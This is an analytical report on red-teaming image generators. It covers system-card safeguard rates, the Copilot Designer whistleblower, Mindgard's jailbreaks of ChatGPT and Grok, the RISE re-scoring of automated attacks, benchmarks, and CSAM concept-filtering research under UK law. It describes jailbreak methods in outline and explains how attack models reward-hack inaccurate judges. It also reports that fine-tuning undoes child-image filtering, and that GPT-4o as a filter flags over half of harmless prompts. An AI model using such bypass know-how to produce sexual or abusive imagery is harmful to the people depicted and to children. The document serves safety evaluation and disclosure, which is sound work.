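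The two checks share few blind spots, which is good support for using both. If they failed independently in standard mode, both would miss about 20 of the 685 bad pictures (12.7% × 22.8%). The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the expected number is about 56 and the actual number was 58. An attacker who looks for a prompt that defeats both checks would probably find more overlap than tests with a fixed list of prompts reveal.

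OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. A language model now checks requests before generation, and another check examines uploaded pictures together with the text to detect malicious edits. On a new run of hostile prompts, unsafe pictures got through 1.09% of the time with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. For sexual prompts the rates were 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%, which are consistent with one, two and four failures in 193 prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant.

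Images 2.0 scored 0.9% in April and 1.64% in September. The prompts or the safeguards must have changed, so a reader can't compare rates across cards.

With Sunburst, the safeguards also blocked far more sexual prompts than violent ones. They blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, while 10.4% led to a harmless picture. For violent prompts, the figures were 16.3% and 83.1%. Protection against sexual images therefore seems to depend mostly on the filters, and a tester who got past them might easily get explicit pictures.

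Neither 2026 card reports how often the system refuses harmless requests, a rate OpenAI published for GPT-4o. Without that figure for the later systems, outsiders can't tell how much of their safety came from refusing more requests. Neither card describes outside red teaming for sexual or violent content, though outside testers may have done some that OpenAI did not report.

### Copilot Designer and the limits of a system card

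Microsoft used DALL·E 3 in its product Copilot Designer. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at the company, spent months testing it. He told Microsoft's board that he worked on red teaming, according to WHDH, a Boston television station.

On 6 March 2024 Jones sent public letters to the board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reports that his main complaint was that the tool added harmful content to pictures when users had made innocent requests. One everyday prompt that mentioned no person sometimes produced a sexualised woman. Jones also listed violence, underage drinking and drug use, and misuse of trademarks and copyrighted material. In the published extracts, he gave no rate for any of these problems.

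OpenAI had described much the same problem with sexualised women five months earlier and reported a rate of 0.7% after its fixes. The two accounts need not conflict, because the companies had put different protections around the same model. Jones told the Associated Press that the "core issue" was in DALL·E 3, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the faults he had found in Copilot Designer. OpenAI warns in its card that its testers could get different results through the API and through ChatGPT. A company that buys access to a model can't assume that the published results apply to its own product.

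That division of work also made it harder to report the faults. Microsoft first told Jones to go to OpenAI, and he did. In December 2023 he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn. By his account, a manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it, and he took it down. He later took the matter to Senate staff and to the attorney general of Washington State.

Jones had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, the company refused, and Jones then asked it to add warnings to the product. He particularly objected to Microsoft marketing the tool as safe for children. Microsoft told the press that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels.

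### Mindgard and ChatGPT

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported two sets of failures to OpenAI in 2026. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes the first. Mindgard found on 1 January that it could get ChatGPT to generate images of invented and real people in sexualised positions, told OpenAI on 28 January, and published the finding on 19 February.

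Mindgard sent OpenAI the second report, about sexualised and violent images, in May and published its account on 22 June. OpenAI had apparently not replied by then. According to the security firm Malwarebytes, when the BBC asked about the findings, OpenAI said it uses multiple safeguards to prevent such images. OpenAI then added more safeguards, and Mindgard's researchers said they had found other ways around them.

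One of the researchers wrote that ChatGPT's filters "completely fell away" and that a murdered woman in one picture must be based on one or more real victims. The claim about the filters fits OpenAI's September figures, in which filters accounted for most of the protection against sexual images. The claim about real victims goes beyond the evidence, because the model may have composed the picture from unrelated ones, and only someone with access to the training data could check.

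In July Mindgard told Axios that the same technique worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, 2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard had a video of a successful attempt from the previous weekend and said that repeated attempts could eventually work.

Both accounts can be true. If an attack works one time in ten and the tries are independent, all ten of ten tries will fail 35% of the time. A developer who tests a reported prompt a few times may wrongly conclude that the fault is gone, or that it never existed. To be 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 tries in which the safeguard held, and the result would apply only to that prompt. Other wordings could still work, which is presumably why Mindgard kept finding successful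 attacks despite new safeguards. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) described another way past the filters on newer models.

### What insiders and outsiders can see

OpenAI's staff can switch safety layers on and off, examine pictures that no user will receive, and count failures across thousands of prompts. Such tests showed them that a prompt check caught 60 bad pictures that the image check missed. Outsiders such as Mindgard see only a picture or a refusal, and unless they publish every failed attempt to get past the safeguards, readers can't work out how often the safeguards fail. Researchers can estimate some of these rates by sending fixed lists of prompts to several commercial systems.

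But insiders mostly measure harms and tactics they have already thought of, on a particular version of the system. Outsiders test what the public uses, including any later changes, and have no launch date to meet. Hired red teamers are in between, since they may see early versions and discuss failures with the people who can repair them, but the company chooses the subjects and decides what to publish. Jones worked for the company selling the product but had to take complaints about the model to a different company.

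### The case for and against publishing

Publication gets attention that a private report may not. OpenAI apparently answered the BBC before it answered Mindgard, and Jones raised his concerns for three months before he wrote to the regulator. Parents and schools also need to know about a product's failures before they decide whether to let children use it. Other developers benefit too, since a weakness in one company's system may exist in another's, as it did with Grok.

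That same transfer is the best argument against publishing the method. A working prompt takes no skill to copy, and it is as useful to someone who wants to make fake nude pictures of a classmate as it is to a developer. A company can often fix a flaw in ordinary software before the finder publishes the details. An image model has no single line of code to correct, so attackers may be able to adapt the published method after a fix. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people.

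Malwarebytes chose not to link to Mindgard's account, partly because even the redacted images might distress readers and partly because OpenAI had apparently not yet responded to the report.

Most of the public benefit of disclosing a flaw doesn't depend on publishing the prompt. Mindgard's February notice names the product, describes the harm in one sentence and gives the dates when Mindgard found, reported and published the problem. That is enough for customers to ask questions and for journalists to press the developer, though other researchers can't verify the claim without the prompt. The finder could share the prompt privately with the developer, with other companies whose systems may have the same weakness, and with an independent tester who can confirm the flaw and the fix.

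A publication deadline still matters, because a developer that could delay indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. The deadline should probably be longer when a failure involves real people's likenesses and the developer is working on a fix, and shorter when the developer doesn't reply.

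## Measuring commercial systems again in 2026

Two automated attacks from 2025, FGPI and RPG-RT, had reported success rates of 85.71% and 31.33% on DALL·E 3, a commercial image generator. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) re-scored attacks of this kind by a standard based on human judgement, and most of the successes no longer counted.

A team at White Circle, an AI security company, published the paper in September. The team tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, and ran some tests on Leonardo.ai and older models. It left out Midjourney, which has no public API suited to controlled tests. Team members labelled about 1,300 pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as successes. The main comparisons cover only female nudity, because all the systems prohibit it and the annotators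 agreed on it most.

### Precision and recall

Most earlier papers relied on automatic judges, and two scores capture their mistakes:

precision = correctly flagged pictures / all flagged pictures

recall = correctly flagged pictures / all pictures that break the rule

The table compares six judges on 189 pictures from DALL·E 3, 53 of which people had labelled as explicit nudity. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

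| Judge | Pictures flagged | Of these, explicit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 24 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Q16 | 111 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| InternVL2 | 120 | 42 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with strict definitions | 55 | 37 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

People judged 53 of these pictures, or 28%, to be explicit. NudeNet was usually right when it flagged a picture, but it missed 49 of the 53. InternVL2, a general model that handles images and text, found most of the explicit pictures, but about 78 of its 120 flags were wrong. The measured rate of explicit pictures would have been 3% using NudeNet and 63% using InternVL2.

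One of the image detectors from ART, the automated search for harmless-looking prompts, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.28. Flagging every picture in the set would give the same scores. ART counted a picture as unsafe if any one detector flagged it, so this detector alone could have produced many false successes. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included many borderline pictures, and the detector may do better on ordinary ones.

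NudeNet's poor recall doesn't discredit the erasure studies that relied on it. Commercial systems' own filters have probably removed the most obvious nudity, leaving NudeNet the harder cases. Its recall reached 0.55 on images from Leonardo.ai, which let explicit content through much more often. NudeNet would presumably also do better on images from Stable Diffusion without filters.

The team got better results from Gemini by giving it a strict written definition of each violation. The team revised these definitions after looking at false alarms in pilot runs, then froze them. Gemini gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores of 0.7 or higher as violations. On a larger set of 582 pictures, raising the cut-off to 0.8 improved precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut recall from 0.84 to 0.39. Some capable models were useless as judges because of refusals. GPT-4.1, for example,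 refused to score 242 of the 582 pictures.

The measured success rate of a whole attack can vary just as much depending on the judge. In *From Seed to Harvest*, one set of attack prompts had a success rate of 12.5% with Q16 as the judge and 1.5% with the Stable Diffusion safety checker.

### How an attack learns to fool its judge

Automated attacks often use the same judge to train the AI model that writes the prompts and to count successful attacks at the end. The judge's score is that model's only feedback on whether it has succeeded, so it learns to write whatever prompts the judge scores highly.

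This goes wrong most easily on a well-defended system, which blocks nearly all explicit pictures and lets harmless ones through. Suppose 1,000 prompts yield 4 explicit pictures and 200 harmless, mildly suggestive ones. A judge that catches half of the explicit pictures and wrongly flags 30% of the suggestive ones will reward the prompt writer 62 times, 60 of them for harmless pictures. Further training will produce more harmless pictures of the same sort, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

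Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three attacks and scored the output twice, first with the kind of judge the attacks' inventors had used and then with Gemini. They ran two of the attacks on a local test system, the image model FLUX.2 behind OpenAI's moderation service.

| Attack | Target | Success by its own judge | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Local test system | 100% | 0% |
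| FGPI, imitated | Local test system | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 pictures from 990 requests (0.3%) |

In the RPG-RT row, the earlier figure counts prompts and the later one counts pictures, which exaggerates the fall. Three pictures can come from at most three of the 33 prompts, so the share of prompts that succeeded still fell sharply, from 52% to at most 9%.

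Training with Gemini as the judge improved all three attacks. Curiosity's success rate per picture rose from 0% to 13.0%, the FGPI imitation's from 2.9% to 8.3%, and RPG-RT's from 0.3% to 1.7%. But the gains on the local system depended on a lenient filter. The team had set the system to block pictures that the moderation service scored above 0.85 for sexual content. When the team lowered the cut-off to 0.05, the rates for Curiosity and the FGPI imitation both fell to 0%.

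Training against the strict filter from the start didn't work either, because it produced almost no violations to learn from. With the strict cut-off, 1,550 requests produced three pictures that Gemini counted as violations, compared with 51 from 1,444 requests with the lenient one.

### Why the older attacks failed

Inaccurate judges explain only some of the failures. The team also reran three attacks that rewrite prompts: SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt. On downloadable models, the attacks succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, within a few percentage points of their published rates. On DALL·E 3, both the attacks' own judges and human reviewers scored all three at 0%, so the system was stopping them. OpenAI may have improved it since those attacks first appeared, so a score of zero in 2026 doesn't show that an earlier result was wrong when it was published.

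The evidence against RPG-RT's judge is stronger, because it still marked half the prompts in the new test as successful when almost none of the pictures met the stricter standard. RPG-RT also depended heavily on the human-written prompts it started from. When the team replaced them with simpler ones, Gemini rated none of the results as successful.

The highest published figure, FGPI's 85.71%, remains unconfirmed. FGPI's developers had not released their code, so Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own version and tested it only on the local system. Their results suggest that FGPI's judge counted many harmless pictures as successes, but they don't show how many of FGPI's reported successes on DALL·E 3 were real.

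### What still got through

The team's own attack, also called RISE, searches for general approaches to writing prompts instead of rewriting one prompt at a time. It used 2,500 requests for the search and another 1,500 for the five best approaches. The table gives success rates (in percent) for female nudity in that last stage.

| System | Counted by Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44 | 13.33 |
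| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80 | 9.47 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06 | 3.27 |

People rejected between 35% and 45% of the successes that Gemini had counted, so relying on Gemini alone would have overstated the result considerably, although it was the best judge in the study. The DALL·E 3 figures are consistent with 60 confirmed successes in 450 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 10% and 17%, but they came from only five approaches, so the real uncertainty is larger.

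These rates are per prompt. The program requested three pictures for each prompt and counted a success if any of them broke the rule. On DALL·E 3, the confirmed rate per picture is therefore between 4.4% (if each successful prompt produced one explicit picture) and 13.33% (if each produced three). RPG-RT's improved score of 1.7% is per picture, so RISE's per-prompt rates can't be compared with it directly. By Gemini's count, RISE's rate per picture was at least 8.1%, so RISE was clearly the better attack, though perhaps five times better rather than the 14 times you get by comparing its per-prompt rate with RPG-RT's score.

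The results reflect a persistent attacker who has already discarded the approaches that failed. During the search, the confirmed rates were lower, at 5.16% on DALL·E 3, 5.72% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.52% on GPT-Image-2. On Leonardo.ai, the rate was already 40.1% at the search stage.

The GPT-Image-2 figures also apply only to the default moderation setting. Developers using the API can choose a "low" setting, which the paper describes as much more permissive.

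### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Gemini flagged so many pictures in some other categories that checking them all by hand was impractical. The team estimated the true rate by multiplying Gemini's rate by its precision on a labelled sample. For hateful or dehumanising pictures on DALL·E 3, Gemini counted a success for 69.9% of prompts, and its precision was 0.47:

69.9% × 0.47 ≈ 32.9%

This correction is rough because the precision applies to single pictures, while the success rate applies to prompts, each of which had three chances to produce a violation. If Gemini flagged all three pictures from a prompt, at least one flag is more likely to be right than if it had flagged only one. The correction also ignores violations that Gemini missed.

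People reviewed the nudity successes directly, so those results can be used to check the method. Multiplying by precision would have given 16.4% for DALL·E 3, 8.8% for Nano Banana 2 and 3.4% for GPT-Image-2, compared with confirmed rates of 13.33%, 9.47% and 3.27%. Two estimates were too high and one was too low, all by about three percentage points or less. The method may be less accurate for categories where Gemini makes more mistakes.

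| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (confirmed by people) | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Hateful or dehumanising | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

People also confirmed the 0.9% figure for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other figures below the nudity row are estimates. Comparisons between systems are weak because the team used a different prompt-writing model for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3 and stopped some runs early. The differences within GPT-Image-2 are more informative. Its estimated rate for violence is nearly six times its rate for nudity, which fits OpenAI's finding that the filters on its newer model blocked far more sexual prompts than violent ones.

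### When people disagree about violence

The corrected rates treat the human labels as the truth, but the annotators often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement, kappa (κ), allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree on 70% of pictures and would have agreed on 50% by chance, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For nudity, κ was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the image system. On DALL·E 3's other pictures, κ was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate.

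Some of this disagreement is about what a picture shows. Kharlapenko and colleagues give the example of a red liquid that looks like blood, although the objects around it suggest something innocent. Reviewers may disagree about whether that counts as violence, and a company's rules may not settle the question. The volunteers and raters in Adversarial Nibbler also agreed less about violence than about sex.

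The instructions probably added to the disagreement. Gemini had detailed definitions, but the annotators had no detailed rules or examples. When Gemini flagged a picture that most of them had not called explicit, it may have made a mistake or applied a different definition. Its precision of 0.53 for graphic violence on DALL·E 3 does not separate these two cases, and a better judge could fix only the mistakes.

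A small difference between two violence rates is therefore poor evidence that one system is safer. Testers could get firmer results by giving human reviewers the judge's written definition and reporting how many pictures one reviewer, a majority and all reviewers counted as violations. If agreement were still low, the definition would need revising. For a developer, low agreement also means that some users will see violence the filter was never designed to block and others will get refusals they find absurd.

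### How far to trust the results

The people who labelled the pictures were on the team whose attack was being tested, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which method had produced each picture. They may have unintentionally favoured their own attack, though they rejected a large share of RISE's apparent successes. The team also compared Gemini with six other AI judges, which agreed with it on 75% to 84% of pictures, so its judgements on nudity are not unique to one model.

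The comparison may have put the rival attacks at a disadvantage to RISE. Several depend on starting prompts that their inventors never released, and one used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts, which GPT-4 now refuses to do. The team calls its reimplementations "best effort". Some closely matched published results on downloadable models, which is good evidence that they worked, but a method's inventors might still get better results with it on a commercial system.

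White Circle also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it works in AI security and benefits if customers believe that image filters let prohibited content through and that older tests can't be trusted. It plans to release its code, its test system and the definitions for nudity, violence and self-injury. It is withholding the successful prompts and approaches, and the definitions for hate and suicide. That is sensible, but outsiders who repeat the method still won't be able to check the pictures behind the 13.33% figure.

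The paper says the team coordinates with the affected companies before publication, but it reports no reply or fix from them. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in the same month as the paper. It says the new model's safeguards have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with additions for the risks of more capable models. OpenAI doesn't present these additions as a response to White Circle, and the RISE tests don't cover the new model.

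Another test from 2026 also found uneven protection. *A Safety Report* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana Pro and a rival, Seedream 4.5, reliably suppressed nudity but often missed copyright and political violations. Their rates of compliance with rules drawn from regulation were 65.59% and 57.53%, respectively. Subtracting these from 100 doesn't give attack success rates comparable to White Circle's, because the report measured compliance with those rules and covered a different mix of subjects.

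### Two benchmarks, two definitions of success

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a shared test. Two recent benchmarks attempt this, and they define success differently.

*JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark that Jin, Weng and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the prompt filter, the picture passes the output filter, a judge finds the picture harmful, and the picture matches the original forbidden request. The last condition excludes attacks that produce a harmful but unrelated picture.

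Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, generate two pictures for each of 6,432 prompts and count a prompt as successful if a judge flags either picture. They tell the judge which forbidden element to look for, based on human notes about that prompt. With this help, a fairly small model judges 91.8% of pictures correctly. A filter in normal use can't rely on this method, because no one has noted in advance what might be wrong with each picture.

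If a user asks for a bloody battle and gets a bloodless picture of a naked soldier, both benchmarks' rules would count the attack as a failure, because the picture isn't what the prompt was meant to produce. White Circle's rule would count the same picture as a success in a test for nudity.

Jin and colleagues also had people relabel I2P, an older prompt set that many erasure studies use. The labellers classed 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant, 35.1% as requests for copyrighted material (a category the original labels lacked), and only 2.6% as sexual. The researchers conclude that the original labels are unreliable. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses I2P to test a prompt filter, but less serious for testing an image model, because relabelling the wording doesn't show what a model will draw.

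Jin and colleagues then tested prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 harmful or adversarial ones that people had checked. The table gives results for six filters, in percent.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banned-word list | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| Azure moderation | 32.4 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 43.8 | 0.1 |
| Google moderation | 75.9 | 9.6 |
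| GPT-4o-mini, shown examples | 76.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 54.8 |

GPT-4o caught the most, but it would have refused more than half of harmless users.

A banned-word list did far better in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a forbidden image for 79.0% of prompts, and the list cut this to 11.9%. The two results don't conflict, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their list to cover the benchmark's own categories and had polished the prompts to state the forbidden content clearly. An attack using invented words easily got around their list.

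Zhang and colleagues tested eight downloadable models and no commercial ones. The average share of prompts that produced a forbidden picture ranged from 77.4% for PixArt to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. These rates are high partly because the researchers had dropped prompts that failed to produce the intended picture on Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, FLUX. The researchers conclude that more capable models are riskier because they follow instructions better. The selection of prompts favours that conclusion, but HiDream, a capable model not used in the selection, also had a high rate, at 90.3%.

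The benchmark gives further evidence that developers concentrate on preventing sexual images. PixArt generated explicit pornography for 20.8% of the relevant prompts but scenes of weapons and conflict for 92.8%. However, the benchmark covers a broad list of risks, and a recognisable portrait of a politician can count as a violation. OpenAI has allowed pictures of adult public figures since 2025, so a company could score badly even while following its own rules perfectly.

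### What a comparable rate would need to state

Readers could compare attack success rates from different studies only if each one stated:

- the system and version, the date, the moderation setting, and whether the tester used the API or the consumer product;
- the written definition of a violation, and how borderline pictures count;
- whether the rate is per picture, per prompt or per goal, with the number of tries for each;
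- how the testers chose the prompts, and how many requests they spent finding them;
- who or what judged the pictures, with an automatic judge's cut-off, its precision and recall on pictures from the same system, and the level of agreement among the people who labelled them.

White Circle's main result for DALL·E 3 would then read roughly as follows: "In API tests published in September 2026, 13.33% of prompts produced at least one explicit picture of female nudity in three tries, according to the testers' own reviewers. The testers had first made 2,500 requests to find approaches that worked." The 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3 in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* would need a note that the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on that model or FLUX.

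## Testing for child sexual abuse material when making it is a crime

A red team normally shows that a safeguard has failed by producing the picture it should have blocked. If that picture shows the sexual abuse of a child, producing it is a serious crime in Britain, the United States and many other countries, and keeping it as evidence is usually another. Developers therefore can't test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as they test for nudity or gore. OpenAI tested the filters for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on rule-breaking pictures its own model had generated, but a company that did the same for CSAM would be making the illegal material itself.

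A British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such material, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. The charity found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Offenders also use generated pictures to groom and blackmail children.

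### Removing children from the training data

A model that has seen children and adult sexual content separately may be able to combine them, even if it has never seen an abuse image. A developer therefore has to remove either images of children or adult sexual content from the training data, as well as any known CSAM. Stability AI removed sexual content for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping images of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the non-profits' recommendations.

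*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests whether removing images of children from a model's training data prevents it from generating this material. The researchers chose to filter children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They count drawings and pictures of part of a child's body as well as photographs. A developer could go further and remove all images of people, as the developers of GLIDE, an earlier image model, did. GLIDE then could not draw people, and few users would want such a model.

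The researchers could not legally or ethically check whether their models produced CSAM, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Like CSAM, these images combine a child with something else, and glasses can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look.

### The security game

Creţu and colleagues describe an attack as a game, a device from cryptography. One round has four steps:

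1. The attacker alters the model, or leaves it as it is.
2. The attacker draws a prompt and some starting noise from whatever strategy they have chosen.
3. The model generates a picture.
4. A judge labels the picture, and the attacker wins if the label matches what they wanted.

The label can include more than the subject, such as photorealism, a particular age or the likeness of a particular child. Each added requirement makes the game harder for the attacker to win.

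The measure of difficulty, Q, is the smallest number of tries that gives the attacker at least a 95% chance of one success, by the formula for repeated tries given earlier. If a quarter of pictures succeed, Q is 11. The game also yields a standard for calling a model secure against a given attacker:

t_1 + t_2 × Q ≥ t_max

Here t_1 is the time needed to alter the model, t_2 is the time needed to generate and judge one picture, and t_max is how long the developer wants to delay the attacker. The paper suggests 20 years as an example of t_max.

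That standard is extremely demanding. If each picture takes ten seconds and the attacker does not alter the model, the attacker could make about 63 million pictures in twenty years, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 21 million. To show this by testing alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, a developer would have to generate about 63 million pictures without one success. Nobody can test every prompt or every way of altering a model, so a good result applies only to the attacks tested.

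A defence should make Q enormous for a hosted model and t_1 enormous for a downloadable one. Ideally, altering a downloadable model would take as much effort as training a new one.

### What the detectors missed

Before training any models, Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of finding children in two collections of captioned web pictures, CC3M and LAION-Face. The detectors used the picture, the caption, or both. People had labelled 10,000 pictures from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face. The table gives the results for the best detector of each kind, in percent.

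| Collection | What the detector used | Children caught | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8 | 5.9 |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9 | 10.9 |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9 | 35.0 |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1 | 7.1 |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4 | 13.3 |

Captions helped because they sometimes mention a child that the image detector misses. But the detector that caught 93.9% of children also flagged more than a third of the pictures without any. When the researchers applied it to all of CC3M, it removed 27.2% of the pictures, though only about 7% show a child, so it discarded roughly three pictures without a child for each one that had one.

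The best detector for LAION-Face would have cost about $23,400 to run and taken more than 32 years to process the pictures one at a time. The researchers instead used the detector they had chosen for CC3M, which caught 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face. They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained among the 2.3 million in CC3M, and about 519,000 among the 34 million in LAION-Face. Commercial models are trained on billions of pictures, so the same miss rate would leave millions of pictures of children in their training data.

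### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers then trained a separate model with the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture on each full and each filtered collection. They generated pictures with several strategies and recruited people online to rate their confidence that each picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident. The raters also estimated ages.

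| Model | Tries needed, CC3M | Tries needed, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, prompts from the researchers' own list | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts improved by a program | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further on children | Baseline + 1 | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

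Filtering made the task harder. Raters' confidence fell by more than two points on a seven-point scale when the researchers used the same kind of prompts on the filtered models. But twelve tries, which corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24% per picture, is a trivial obstacle because a user can make twelve pictures in a few minutes.

The ages suggest that filtering worked better than the number of tries implies. The filtered models mostly produced pictures of teenagers, while the unfiltered ones produced pictures of children of about seven. A sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still CSAM, but an invented person has no true age, and some viewers would probably have thought some of these teenagers were adults. In the main count, a picture of a 17-year-old counts as much as one of a 7-year-old. Counting only pictures of young children would probably have made filtering look better, at least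 until someone trained the model further.

Less than an hour of further training on one graphics card undid nearly all the protection, though the people in the pictures still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. Filtering also made no significant difference to models that the researchers tuned to draw one particular child. Only five team members judged those pictures, and the test covered three child actors, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

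A better detector would not have solved this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers used a Pokémon character, a cartoon cat released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They could not get the model to draw the character from its name or from 20 descriptions. After they trained the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. One researcher judged the images, and a cartoon cat is much simpler than a whole category of people. But the example shows that a model can be taught something its original training data completely lacked.

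The British government says offenders take ordinary models and train them on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a specific child. An offender can also use an older, unfiltered model.

### The effect on playgrounds and mothers

Removing pictures of children from the training data also removes whatever tends to appear with them. Creţu and colleagues asked their models for pictures of playgrounds, women and mothers. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because every picture in that collection contains a face and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. The filtered CC3M model had no such trouble. More than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, so the model probably still had enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

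Both filtered models drew older mothers. The LAION-Face model also became more likely to draw women and mothers as paintings or in another artificial style. Mothers were sometimes easier to generate than before, perhaps because the remaining pictures showed the mother alone.

The researchers tested whether a detector with fewer false alarms would reduce the side effects. It solved two problems on LAION-Face but created two on CC3M, where the model drew fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most of these comparisons but, as with erased dog breeds, an average over many subjects can hide serious damage to a few.

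### How much does a child in glasses tell us?

Some findings don't depend on the stand-in. The detectors missed at least 6% of children, and the filtered models had trouble with playgrounds. A developer considering filtering out images of children can rely on both results, though newer detectors may do better.

The figure of twelve tries is much less transferable, because glasses are a small addition to a face, while sexual abuse involves bodies, poses and often more than one person. The stand-in also covers only pictures with visible faces, and real abuse images may have none. A model that can put glasses on a child may be unable to draw a convincing abuse scene. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the two tasks.

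Another problem is that the filtered models could have learned to depict children in glasses directly from examples. The filter left thousands of children in the data, and some of them presumably wore glasses, since children in glasses are common in ordinary photographs. A model whose developers had removed all known abuse images would have to combine the separate concepts itself to produce CSAM, which is probably harder.

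Other differences could make an offender more likely to succeed. Commercial models learn from far more pictures than the researchers' small models did and are better at unusual combinations. The researchers needed fewer tries with the larger of their two collections, which is consistent with this, though two collections are too few to establish a trend. Offenders are also more persistent than ordinary users, can share what they learn, and may not mind waiting days for a result.

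The researchers argue that a stand-in can show that a defence is too weak, even if it can't show that one is strong enough. That seems right for further training, where the Pokémon result and offenders' behaviour both support it. It is less certain for prompts alone, since a filter that fails to prevent an easy combination might still prevent a difficult one. A developer of a hosted model could reasonably keep filtering as one of several safeguards, but shouldn't cite a good result with glasses as evidence that its model can't produce CSAM, because only a test for CSAM itself would show how often the model produces it.

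### The British testing defence

Britain has started to make such tests possible. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates a new offence and a power to protect authorised testers.

Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program, file or online service for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. It was already illegal to make, possess or distribute the images, including AI-generated ones, but not to possess a model tuned to produce them.

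A general-purpose model that someone could misuse is not obviously "made or adapted" for abuse images, and according to the government's factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. Red teams face a greater legal risk. To test whether an offender could undo a safeguard by further training, they may have to do that training themselves, and they would then have adapted a model for the forbidden purpose. The offence has defences for people investigating crime, for the intelligence services and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, but none for a company or university testing a model.

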